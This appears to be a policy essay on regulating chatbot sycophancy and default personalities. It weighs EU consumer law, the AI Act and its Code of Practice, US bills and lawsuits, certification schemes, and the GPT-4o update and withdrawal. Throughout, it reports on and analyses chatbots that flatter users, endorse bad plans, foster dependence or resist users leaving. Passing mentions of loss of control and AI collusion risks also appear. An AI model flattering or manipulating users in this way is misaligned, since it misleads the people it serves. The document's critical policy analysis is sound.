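The general rule in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A regulator need not show the kind of injury that US law requires. If a practice is foreseeably likely to affect only a particularly vulnerable group, the test is its likely effect on the average member of that group.

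This makes some cases easier than in the United States and others harder. Flattery that persuades a lonely user to keep paying for a subscription could breach the directive even if the user suffers no further harm. The directive is hard to apply when flattery persuades someone to leave a good job, which does more damage, because resigning is not a decision about buying the chatbot.

The European Commission has already found gaps in this area. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that a review of the directive and two other consumer laws identified dark patterns, addictive design and personalised targeting that exploits vulnerabilities as key problems. According to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2025), the Commission's planned response, the Digital Fairness Act, will cover these practices, with a particular focus on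 minors.

A default that flatters every user equally involves no personalisation, so the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would cover it only if it counted as a dark pattern or as addictive design. That depends on wording the EU has yet to settle. Europe.Table's *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Commission intended to present its proposal at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before the Act can protect anyone from a sycophantic chatbot.

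The case for binding rules has political support in the EU. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a resolution asking the Commission to address "persuasive technologies" in the Digital Fairness Act, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. In March 2026 a coalition of 86 campaign groups and more than 100 academics called for binding rules on dark patterns and addictive design, according to MLex's *EU digital fairness law should tackle dark patterns, addictive design, groups say* (2026).

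### A non-personified default for minors

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require a "non-personified" default for chatbot users under 18. Under the plan in ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, a chatbot would consistently identify itself as an automated system and write in an informational tone. It would not express emotions, promise loyalty, or use language that simulates a human personality.

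A verified guardian could change the setting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would test different kinds of replies and write guidance. A company could also get an exemption, allowing its chatbot to have a human-like style from the start, if the Federal Trade Commission judged its safety testing to be robust.

ARI relies on the finding that most people of any age keep the settings they are given. It also cites a study in which adolescents who preferred a chatbot with a more personal style had higher stress and anxiety. This suggests that a warm default would appeal most to the teenagers ARI is most worried about, but it doesn't show that the style does harm, since unhappy teenagers may be more drawn to it.

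ARI's plan would mandate a persona, although ARI presents it as removing one. A chatbot that writes impersonally and never jokes still has a recognizable manner, and under the plan the government would have chosen that manner.

Parts of the plan could extend to adults. An adult loses little if a chatbot has to identify itself as a machine and may not promise devotion unless asked. The compulsory informational tone is harder to justify. Adults have no guardian to change the setting, so they would have to be able to change it themselves. The rule would then affect only people who never change the setting, though that is still a good deal of influence if ARI is right about defaults. In *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, a Canadian policy brief about young people, Hayes suggests letting users adjust a chatbot's human-like cues and how far it mirrors their emotions. Such controls would be less intrusive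 and would suit adults too.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) propose a model law that covers every chatbot and users of all ages. They work for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Their bill addresses the possible effects of a manipulative personality but never mentions flattery or sycophancy.

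The bill would require every operator to assess its chatbot for the risk of death, attempted suicide, psychiatric emergencies, compulsive use and emotional dependence, and to publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. It defines emotional dependence as relying on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. Signs include distress at the prospect of losing access. Operators could profile users' emotions only as far as a user's express request required, and they would have to remind users every hour that they were talking to a chatbot.

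The June text protects adults less than minors. It requires operators to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of these harms, but only for users they know or should know are minors. An earlier draft from January 2026, also by Winters and colleagues, required operators to mitigate risks to users of every age, under rules the attorney general would write. Under the June text, an operator that discovered its default personality was making adults dependent would have to publish information about the risk but would have no direct duty to reduce it.

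Liability partly fills that gap. The bill would make an operator liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the operator had taken all reasonable care. This would give companies a financial reason to fix a dangerous default without telling them what personality to adopt. But the bill does not define injury, so courts would have to decide whether it includes money a user lost on a business plan the chatbot had overpraised. Strict liability might also lead companies to have their chatbots end conversations with distressed users, which would reduce the companies' legal risk without necessarily helping those users.

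For adults, the simplest improvement would be to restore the January duty to mitigate and list sycophancy among the risks operators must assess. Companies would still choose their chatbots' personalities.

### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new rules can reply that consumer protection and liability law already covers all this. EPIC, one of the model bill's backers, supports part of this argument in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), where it wrote that "no law has an AI exemption".

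Florida's suit is the natural test. Attorney General James Uthmeier, who had also signed the December 2025 letter, sued OpenAI and its chief executive on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Florida seeks damages, permanent court orders and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The state did not need a chatbot statute to sue on behalf of adults as well as minors.

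Existing law may allow drastic remedies even before trial. In late September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

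In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) says that the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a "playbook" and that it signals to lawmakers which "purported problems" might deserve a statutory ban. Uthmeier evidently wants more than existing law provides. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that he is seeking legislation to impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Because that proposal concerns crime rather than flattery, it only partly supports the case for personality rules.

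The greater difficulty is that Florida could win without resolving any question about personality. Its complaint covers drug advice, missing age checks and misleading advertisements as well as sycophancy, and a jury could find OpenAI liable on any of these. A settlement might resolve even less. Other companies would learn that chatbot failures can be expensive, but not how much agreement is too much or what tests to run before a release.

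Courts can therefore punish severe cases under existing law, with the advantage that plaintiffs must prove injury. But lawsuits are a poor way to set a minimum that every company must meet in advance, as the competition argument requires. A duty to test for sycophancy and act on the results would set that minimum and give courts a clearer standard for deciding cases.

### Banning a trait or prescribing a personality

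The consumer-protection argument supports restricting unwarranted praise and agreement as defects, because users like them, may not notice the harm, and reward the companies that supply them. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that falsely claims to be human or to love its user. Lawmakers can ban these traits, preferably by requiring companies to follow procedures to prevent them, without regulating anything else about the chatbot.

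The case for mandating a persona also depends on one manner being better for nearly everyone than the alternatives companies would otherwise offer. Hidden defects do not establish that. Users can tell within a minute whether a chatbot is formal or chatty, and can leave if they dislike the style, so competition should work reasonably well for tone. Some forms of warmth may even protect users. The premise is most plausible for young children, who may not understand what they are talking to, so ARI's proposal is stronger for a nine-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old student.

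A mandated persona could also fail to prevent sycophancy. A chatbot could call itself a machine, avoid the word "I", show no feeling, and still tell a user that a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe, has potential.

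## The case for codes of practice and certification

A chatbot can be cheerful or dry when it warns someone that a soggy cereal cafe will probably lose money. Supporters of codes and certification want the state to require the warning and let the developer choose the tone. The state, or a body it approves, would publish a standard, require evidence that a chatbot meets it, and have someone other than the developer check.

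Supporters of codes and certification accept that competition can reward flattery but doubt that legislators can write good rules about conversation. New York's legislators rewrote their flattery ban between drafts and still left the word undefined. A technical standard is easier to revise than a statute, and its drafters can look at test results first. The European Union already has a code of this kind for AI models, although most of it concerns dangers other than a chatbot's manner.

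### How the EU's code of practice works

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with how a model behaves.

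Companies that decline to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can prove compliance by following the Code, with less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods offer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. For that reason, Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, expects the Code to serve as a benchmark even for them.

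Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice. The European Commission now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Few of these companies have obligations under the safety chapter, which covers only models "with systemic risk". These are roughly the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting wrote in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The Commission's enforcement powers started only on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, 2026), so it is too early to judge how it treats a signatory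 that falls short.

### How the Code handles manipulation

The company must assess every model the safety chapter covers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, both of which seem to fit a persuasive chatbot.

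The assessment runs as follows:

1. The company writes scenarios in which its model could cause the harm.
2. It gathers outside information, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model with the best available methods.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the result with risk tiers that it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back, restricts it or withdraws it, adds safeguards, and assesses it again.

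The company sets its own tiers and must define them by the model's capabilities. Including the model's tendencies is optional. This matters a great deal for personality, because how persuasive a model can be doesn't determine whether it is candid or flattering. A company could follow every step and carefully measure how well its model changes minds when instructed to, without learning whether the model gives honest feedback on a mediocre poem.

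In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) reads the manipulation clause as aimed at people who use AI to persuade others, and wants the Commission to clarify that it also covers a chatbot's influence on its own users. Even then, it would be hard to call a chatbot's overpraising of millions of cover letters "strategic".

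### Whether the Code reaches sycophancy

The Code's list of ten tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk includes discriminatory bias, lawlessness and colluding with other AI systems, but not sycophancy.

The list is not exhaustive, however, and some of its entries come close to describing flattery. One is "misalignment with human intent", which would apply to a model that flatters users even though its developer's guidelines discourage it. Another is a tendency to produce misinformation. The Code's glossary defines deception to include any behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which might cover a chatbot that keeps endorsing its users' mistakes. Companies must also look for risks beyond the main four, and the examples they have to consider include risks to public mental health.

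The best counterargument is that the Code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and sycophancy is not. Goutbeek points out that people formed intense attachments to older and weaker chatbots, which the computing-power threshold would exclude. A company could therefore argue that sycophancy falls outside the safety chapter. The safer reading is that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may ask a company about sycophancy, but no signatory has clearly promised to measure it.

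Another part of the chapter is more relevant to personality. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that includes a specification of how the model should behave. The specification must cover the model's principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, the topics it refuses, and its system prompt. Chan's first example of such a principle is OpenAI's "Don't be sycophantic".

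Chan argues that the specification must include only behaviour with a significant bearing on systemic risk, which raises the same doubt about flattery. But the brief suggests that the AI Office can ask why a specification omits sycophancy if the company tests for it, since the company presumably intends its model not to be sycophantic. Chan also thinks that companies must hand over the system prompts for all their own products, because the same model can have different instructions in a chat app and in the version for software developers.

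The public may see little of this, because signatories must publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### The GPT-4o update under the Code

Under the Code, a company that deliberately changes a released model may have to finish a full new assessment before the change goes live. One of the listed triggers is a material change in the model's tendencies through further post-training. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o predates the Code, but it appears to fit that trigger well.

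But the duty applies only if the change undermines the company's reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI could have said that flattery did not affect those reasons.

OpenAI might also have avoided outside testers. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but not for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new version must score no higher on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor gains, and the company must know of no change in its tendencies that would foreseeably add to the risk. An update that made a model more flattering without making it much more capable could pass. The second condition depends on what the company knows, so it is easier to meet for a company that has not tested for such changes. OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy and had no result to disclose.

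The simplest fix would be to add sycophancy to the list of tendencies and require companies to test for it. The drafters wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, suggesting every two years, and to issue guidance in between, which would give it an opportunity to make this change.

The Code's rules on serious incidents already cover harms outside its list of risks. A signatory must report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model led to a death, and within 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The company must also analyse the cause, including the replies that contributed. A case in which a chatbot's months of agreement fed a user's delusions could qualify whether or not sycophancy counts as a systemic risk. These reports help officials learn from disasters, but they don't cover lesser harms, such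 as those from bad career advice.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Two articles of the AI Act apply to chatbots whether or not a company signs the Code, and both protect adults.

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as Inside Privacy quotes it. The techniques must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect. Paul, Weiss explain that significant harm must also be reasonably likely. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

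Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether a flattering default could break this ban. Goutbeek thinks a violation would be very hard to prove. Users know they are talking to a chatbot, so nothing is subliminal in the usual sense, and purpose is difficult to show when the behaviour emerged from training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even without intent to manipulate. The law firm Freshfields reports the Commission's position that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

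These readings can be reconciled. The technique itself must be aimed at influencing users, but a regulator probably doesn't need an executive's written admission of manipulation. If a chatbot flatters because its developer misjudged a reward signal, its influence is largely incidental. A company would be much more exposed to enforcement if it measured the flattery, saw that it brought users back and kept it for that reason. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely, which rules out most ordinary flattery.

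### The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and a company cannot rely on it if the public, including children or elderly people, can use the product. OpenAI therefore cannot omit the notice on the grounds that ChatGPT is well known. Mentioning AI in the terms and conditions or calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough.

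One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary where users may be in distress or form emotional attachments. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

The article governs how a chatbot describes itself, which is one element of its default personality. It restricts chatbots much less than the non-personified default that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for minors, because a chatbot can identify itself as AI and still tell jokes.

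### Standards closer to personality

Australia has a code that deals more directly with chatbots people befriend. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares it with New York's and California's 2025 laws on companion chatbots and OpenAI's policies. The paper sorts the measures into "locks and blocks", such as age gates and content filters; relational measures, which address unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots; and accountability measures.

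The Australian code is strong on locks and blocks and very strong on accountability. The eSafety Commissioner, a public official, administers it, and it is enforceable, so a company cannot decline to take part as Meta did in Europe. But Fraser and colleagues find it needs more on harmful relationship dynamics. They call OpenAI's policies world-leading on unhealthy relationships but light on accountability and transparency.

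That suggests the developer knows more about the behaviour that matters and the regulator is better at checking it, which is a fairly good argument for certification. Fraser and colleagues would go further and impose a general, open-ended duty of care. They think lists of specific harms miss the power a company gains by supplying intimacy to millions of people, and this objection also applies to certification, since a certificate is partly a list.

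In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on emulated empathy for systems that detect or simulate human feelings. The standard is voluntary and offers developers ethical considerations and good practices, but it doesn't set a threshold for acceptable flattery.

Goutbeek's proposal is the closest to a test of default personality. An independent body would rate chatbots the way Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, rates cars, and would publish the results for comparison. The ratings would cover general-purpose chatbots when people use them for emotional support, which many adults do without having looked for a companion. The body would test for sycophancy, poor responses in a crisis, and guilt-inducing replies when a user tries to leave, such as "I'll miss you so much". A bad rating would bring bad publicity, and regulators could use the findings as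 evidence.

Goutbeek leaves open who would run the testing. The AI Office has technical staff, but too few, and its job is supervision rather than consumer advice. The alternatives are a non-profit backed by governments, consumer groups and health bodies, or a few member states that start testing on their own. In any case, Goutbeek wants EU law to stop companies from obstructing the tests, for example by changing their terms of service to exclude testers.

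### A sketch of a personality certificate

A certificate for the default personality of general-purpose chatbots could combine these elements in four parts.

1. **A published behaviour statement.** The developer describes how its chatbot should behave before anyone changes the settings: how it responds to poor work, when it offers opinions, how it describes itself. The largest developers already write much of this for the AI Office.
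2. **A common test set.** Every chatbot goes through the same conversations. In one a user presents a flawed business plan, in another the user insists on a wrong answer, and in a third a lonely user tries to say goodbye after two hours. The testers publish their method and some examples but keep the rest secret.
3. **An outside tester.** A public authority approves the laboratories and assigns one to each developer, so nobody can shop around for a lenient one. The laboratory uses the same app as ordinary customers, with the default settings and the real system prompt.
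4. **A retest after every update,** including changes to the system prompt.

To pass, a chatbot would have to match its developer's statement and also meet a minimum standard that applies to all chatbots. The statement alone would be too weak a test, because a developer could pass by promising very little.

Suppose that to be certified, a chatbot must point out the main flaw in at least 90% of 500 bad business plans. A formal chatbot does so in 94% of them and a warm, chatty one in 93%, so both pass and keep their personalities. A third does so in only 71% and fails, even if users like it best. Its developer can fix the problem and still keep most of the chatbot's personality. The certificate depends on whether anyone can score such conversations reliably.

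The tests would need to be broad, because five hundred short exchanges in English would miss several kinds of failure. Goutbeek warns that a model may be too agreeable with lonely users while staying balanced on factual questions, and that it may behave worse in some of the EU's 24 official languages than in English. Some failures appear only in very long conversations.

A harder problem is giving companies a reason to want the certificate. If flattery brings a developer 5 million users and the certificate brings it 1 million, it will give up the certificate. A purely voluntary certificate therefore doesn't solve the competition problem that supporters of binding rules describe. Goutbeek would require companies to show consumers their results, good or bad, as appliance makers do with energy labels. Schools and public agencies could also refuse to buy uncertified chatbots. Or courts could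 accept a certificate as evidence that an operator took reasonable measures, which would matter under a law like California's. That last incentive is probably the strongest. It is also the most dangerous, because an outdated certificate could protect a company whose chatbot has since become worse.

### Will the audits turn into paperwork?

Much of the EU Code concerns documents, namely frameworks, reports, justifications and their updates. California's audits also focus on an operator's policies. A company can have excellent documents and still release a chatbot that flatters users, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

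Understaffing makes this worse. The Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development. Officials who are short of time will tend to check that a report has arrived rather than assess its contents.

The best reply is to have outsiders test the product. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that access for researchers has to be a legal right. Social media companies began to let researchers see internal data in about 2017, but no US law required it, and the companies could withdraw access. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.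 In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram.

Belli sees AI companies repeating the pattern. Belli writes that under the AI Act and California's law on frontier models, the company largely runs its own evaluation, picks the method and defines the harmful behaviour. This is a little harsh on the EU Code. Signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators, may not retaliate against those who test responsibly, and can delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. But the criticism holds for sycophancy, which no evaluator has to examine, and whenever a company uses one of the exemptions, including the one for companies that search early for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

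Belli prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines what "safe" means and has national authorities check samples. The certificate's common minimum would work the same way, with the laboratory's test conversations as the samples.

Belli acknowledges that the comparison has a limit. Anyone can buy a yoghurt and analyse it, but only the user and the company see a real conversation. A tester who pretends to be lonely for an afternoon is not in the same position as someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year. Studying real users would help, perhaps through conversations they donate. This is difficult with psychiatric patients in the EU because, according to Goutbeek, a clinical study would legally make the chatbot a medical device. Certification can therefore show how a chatbot behaves in tests, but it is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot affects the people who depend on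 it most.

### Will large firms write the rules?

The standard would constrain the companies that know most about chatbot behaviour. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice signatories* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft belong to a task force on implementing the EU Code. The task force works on guidance, technical developments and research. If the Commission added sycophancy to the Code, these firms would be well placed to argue for a measure that their models already pass. They could also afford expensive tests that a small competitor could not.

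The AI Office chairs the task force, and independent experts drafted the Code with comments from civil society as well as industry. Smaller companies also get simpler reporting. These safeguards help, but they don't stop the participants with the most resources from having the most to say. It would be sensible to let companies comment publicly on a personality certificate's test methods but not vote on its pass mark. Without any code, large firms would have no less influence, because each would decide alone how much its chatbot flatters.

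The US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The code is not fully voluntary, since companies that sign it receive lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### Can a certificate keep up with updates?

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days, or about a month, as an appropriate length for most evaluations. A developer that updated its chatbot monthly and waited for a full retest each time would almost always be waiting. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, was released and withdrawn in less than a week.

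It would help to have both a short test and a full one. Every update would go through the short, automated test before release, which might take hours. The laboratory would run the full test a few times a year or whenever the short one showed a marked change. The Code already makes a similar distinction between "lighter-touch" evaluations and full assessments. The laboratory could also test the live product on random dates to catch unannounced changes to the system prompt. A short test would have had a fair chance of catching the April 2025 update, but less chance of catching the milder sycophancy of the version that replaced it.

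A strict rule of retesting before release could prolong the harm. OpenAI would have had to wait for a laboratory to open before making its Sunday-night edit to the system prompt. The certificate would therefore need an exception that lets developers release urgent repairs first and have them tested within days.

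## The case for leaving personality to developers and users

Opponents of standardization don't think a developer should need approval to change a chatbot's manner, so they aren't asking for a better exception for urgent repairs. They argue that the right personality makes a chatbot safer and that different users want different personalities. They also expect rules to lag behind the products they regulate. Most of them are responding to bills about minors, but much of their case is stronger for adults, who can choose a chatbot for themselves.

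### How a personality can protect users

Several American bills treat a chatbot's resemblance to a person as the danger. *The Best AI Has a Personality* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that how human-like a chatbot is doesn't indicate whether it is safe.

A social media platform can filter a post before anyone reads it, but no outside filter can anticipate all of a chatbot conversation, because it branches at every reply. The model's own training therefore has to determine when it refuses a request or pushes back. The Foundation thinks a stable character makes this behaviour consistent, and expects a model trained on human ratings to drift toward flattery without one. Shapira and colleagues' work on reward models gives that expectation some support, although they studied ratings rather than characters.

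The Foundation's example is Khanmigo, a tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Khanmigo has a Socratic persona and answers a student's question with another question instead of giving the solution. The Foundation says Khanmigo's warmth and patience also keep students interested without simulated affection.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that would require age checks and bar minors from AI companions, might make Khanmigo illegal for minors. An amended version from May 2026 covers, among others, any chatbot that has a lasting persona and claims to be sentient, a fictional character or a "social entity". The Foundation concludes that this describes every deployed model, but it leaves out the condition that the chatbot must claim to be one of these things. A chatbot that has a consistent manner and calls itself software isn't obviously making such a claim, though "social entity" is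 vague enough to create some legal risk.

Khanmigo is also only an illustration, because the Foundation does not compare it with a drier tutor that follows the same rule against giving answers. Such a tutor might protect students just as well.

The broader point holds despite these problems, because what matters is how a character behaves. The Foundation itself describes a dangerous chatbot as one that flatters a user's worst impulses, simulates romance and resists letting people log off. Its argument is therefore a strong objection to the non-personified default that ARI proposes for minors, but a much weaker one to a ban on flattery.

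Even a narrow ban could have side effects. The Foundation notes that making a model kinder can also make it dishonest, and that a small change of wording in training can alter its whole emotional tone. A developer who trains a chatbot hard to avoid praise might also make it cold to someone in distress.

The Foundation concedes that personas erode in long conversations, and it attributes several of the best-known chatbot disasters to this erosion. This weakens its case, because the people who talk to a chatbot longest may get the least protection from its character. The Foundation treats the erosion as a research problem, which it is, but developers should test for it in the meantime.

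### Users want different things from the same chatbot

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analyzes 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with about 11 million members. The researchers read discussions to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

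Some users dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem valued ChatGPT's validation. They said it had helped them recognize abuse or manage autistic meltdowns, and some credited it with saving their lives. Another user, who had health anxiety, blamed the same agreeableness for making the anxiety worse. When this person asked for figures about illnesses, ChatGPT supplied them without question and offered to do more. No single default would have suited all these people.

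The study is much better evidence that such users exist than of how many there are. It classed 9.96% of the discussion as positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% as negative, but the near-tie means little because the search terms included "empathy" and "friendliness" as well as "flattery", and even "letter" and "press". A program that matches words to an emotion dictionary also can't distinguish enjoying flattery from liking kind treatment. Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically skilled than the general public, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody measured whether the people who felt helped got better.

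Some of what users praised may not be sycophancy. One commenter, who claimed to work in mental wellness, admired GPT-4o for telling people that seeking support had taken immense courage. If it had, the reply was accurate as well as kind, and a ban on unwarranted praise wouldn't apply to it. But a developer can rarely know how much courage a stranger needed. If each mistake could bring a fine, a cautious company would probably train its chatbot to avoid all such remarks, and the users who most wanted them would no longer get them.

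Noshin and colleagues would instead vary a chatbot's agreeableness by subject. It would state the risks first when discussing health or safety, but could be more validating when less is at stake. They suggest that validation may have a therapeutic use under professional supervision, which most ChatGPT users don't have. Isolated people may have the most to gain from a validating chatbot, but users in the study thought they were also the most likely to become dependent.

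### Rules for last year's chatbot

Default personalities change quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default with a new system prompt. Seven weeks later it retired the previous generation, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Meanwhile, New York's flattery ban went through three versions before the governor signed it.

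The Business Council of New York State objected to the first of those texts, which banned "I", "my" and "me", pointing out that a shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options for you". That objection no longer applies because the legislature dropped the pronoun ban, but another of the Council's examples still does. A tutor that told a student "I think you did a great job on that answer" would have been offering a personal opinion under the first draft. It probably still would be under the enacted law, and the remark might also count as flattery.

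The Council also complained that the attorney general's power to add to the list of unsafe features would keep changing what companies have to comply with. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that law freezes design. A list that an official can amend is less likely to become outdated but harder for companies to predict, and industry groups tend to object to whichever of these problems a bill has. A duty to test and mitigate would address both problems better, since it doesn't need rewriting every time a model changes.

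The Council's request for patience was more reasonable. New York's earlier law on companion chatbots had been in force for less than six months when the Council wrote, and the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it.

Ambrose (2026), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to sycophancy rules in particular. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues that "sycophancy" is too broad a term to regulate, since one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic.

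Ambrose was writing in August 2026, before either state's law was final. The phrase the report quotes from New York's bill, "outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy", appears to come from the first draft, which restricted flattery only when it came ahead of a user's safety. That wording would not have restricted saying "thank you". The enacted text has no safety condition, so it is less clear that "thank you" is allowed, and the objection is stronger than when Ambrose made it. The objection to California's law is now weaker, because the legislature replaced "excessively sycophantic", the phrase Ambrose attacked, with wording about praise or flattery disproportionate to the context, which doesn't cover ordinary politeness.

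Ambrose also cites research from Anthropic that found that only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic, and infers that a ban would cover more technology than necessary. But at that rate, someone who asked ten questions a day would get a sycophantic answer almost daily. A low average also doesn't help someone who gets a flattering answer about whether to quit a job.

### What companies offer instead

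The largest developers publish their own standards in place of a public one. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Constantin reports that Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Nobody yet knows which approach produces better behaviour, which is a fair argument against a government picking one.

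Developers might also lose the freedom to change a chatbot's style. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec removed most of the detailed style guidance, and style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a regulator had written the old "warm, empathetic, and helpful" style into a standard, OpenAI would have needed permission to drop it.

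OpenAI kept its firmer default of objectivity, so the model is not supposed to take a side just to please the user. Under the Spec, if a user cheerfully describes a plan to put all their savings into one company, the chatbot may match the cheerful tone but should still mention the danger. Supporters of certification make a similar distinction between tone and candour, so the two camps disagree more about who should check chatbots than about how a good one behaves.

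Settings let users adjust a chatbot's personality. ChatGPT offers base styles such as Friendly, along with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*. Ambrose adds that parents could use similar controls to limit sycophantic language for their children. Adults can set the controls themselves, but the controls don't help people who never change them.

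It is also unclear how much these settings change. A chatbot set to be blunt can use fewer words and still endorse a bad plan. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study found that customization made ChatGPT push back more, while others thought it made the model less intelligent and stopped using it for emotional matters.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI saw how attached users were to a chatbot's personality when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users about two weeks' notice.

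Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash. Of these, 402 expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, 192 described relying on it for practical purposes, such as a work routine built around it, and 93 did both. Some users were angry mainly about losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

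*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 8,500 were about experiences with GPT-4o itself, and slightly more were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Others discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. A government could address these complaints by requiring longer notice, without deciding what any chatbot should be like.

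Researchers disagree about how much of the reaction was preference and how much was dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets it as grief from attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. That seems too sweeping. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers Japanese and English speakers, one person reported crying all morning, but another thought the new model reasoned badly and wanted the old one as an option.

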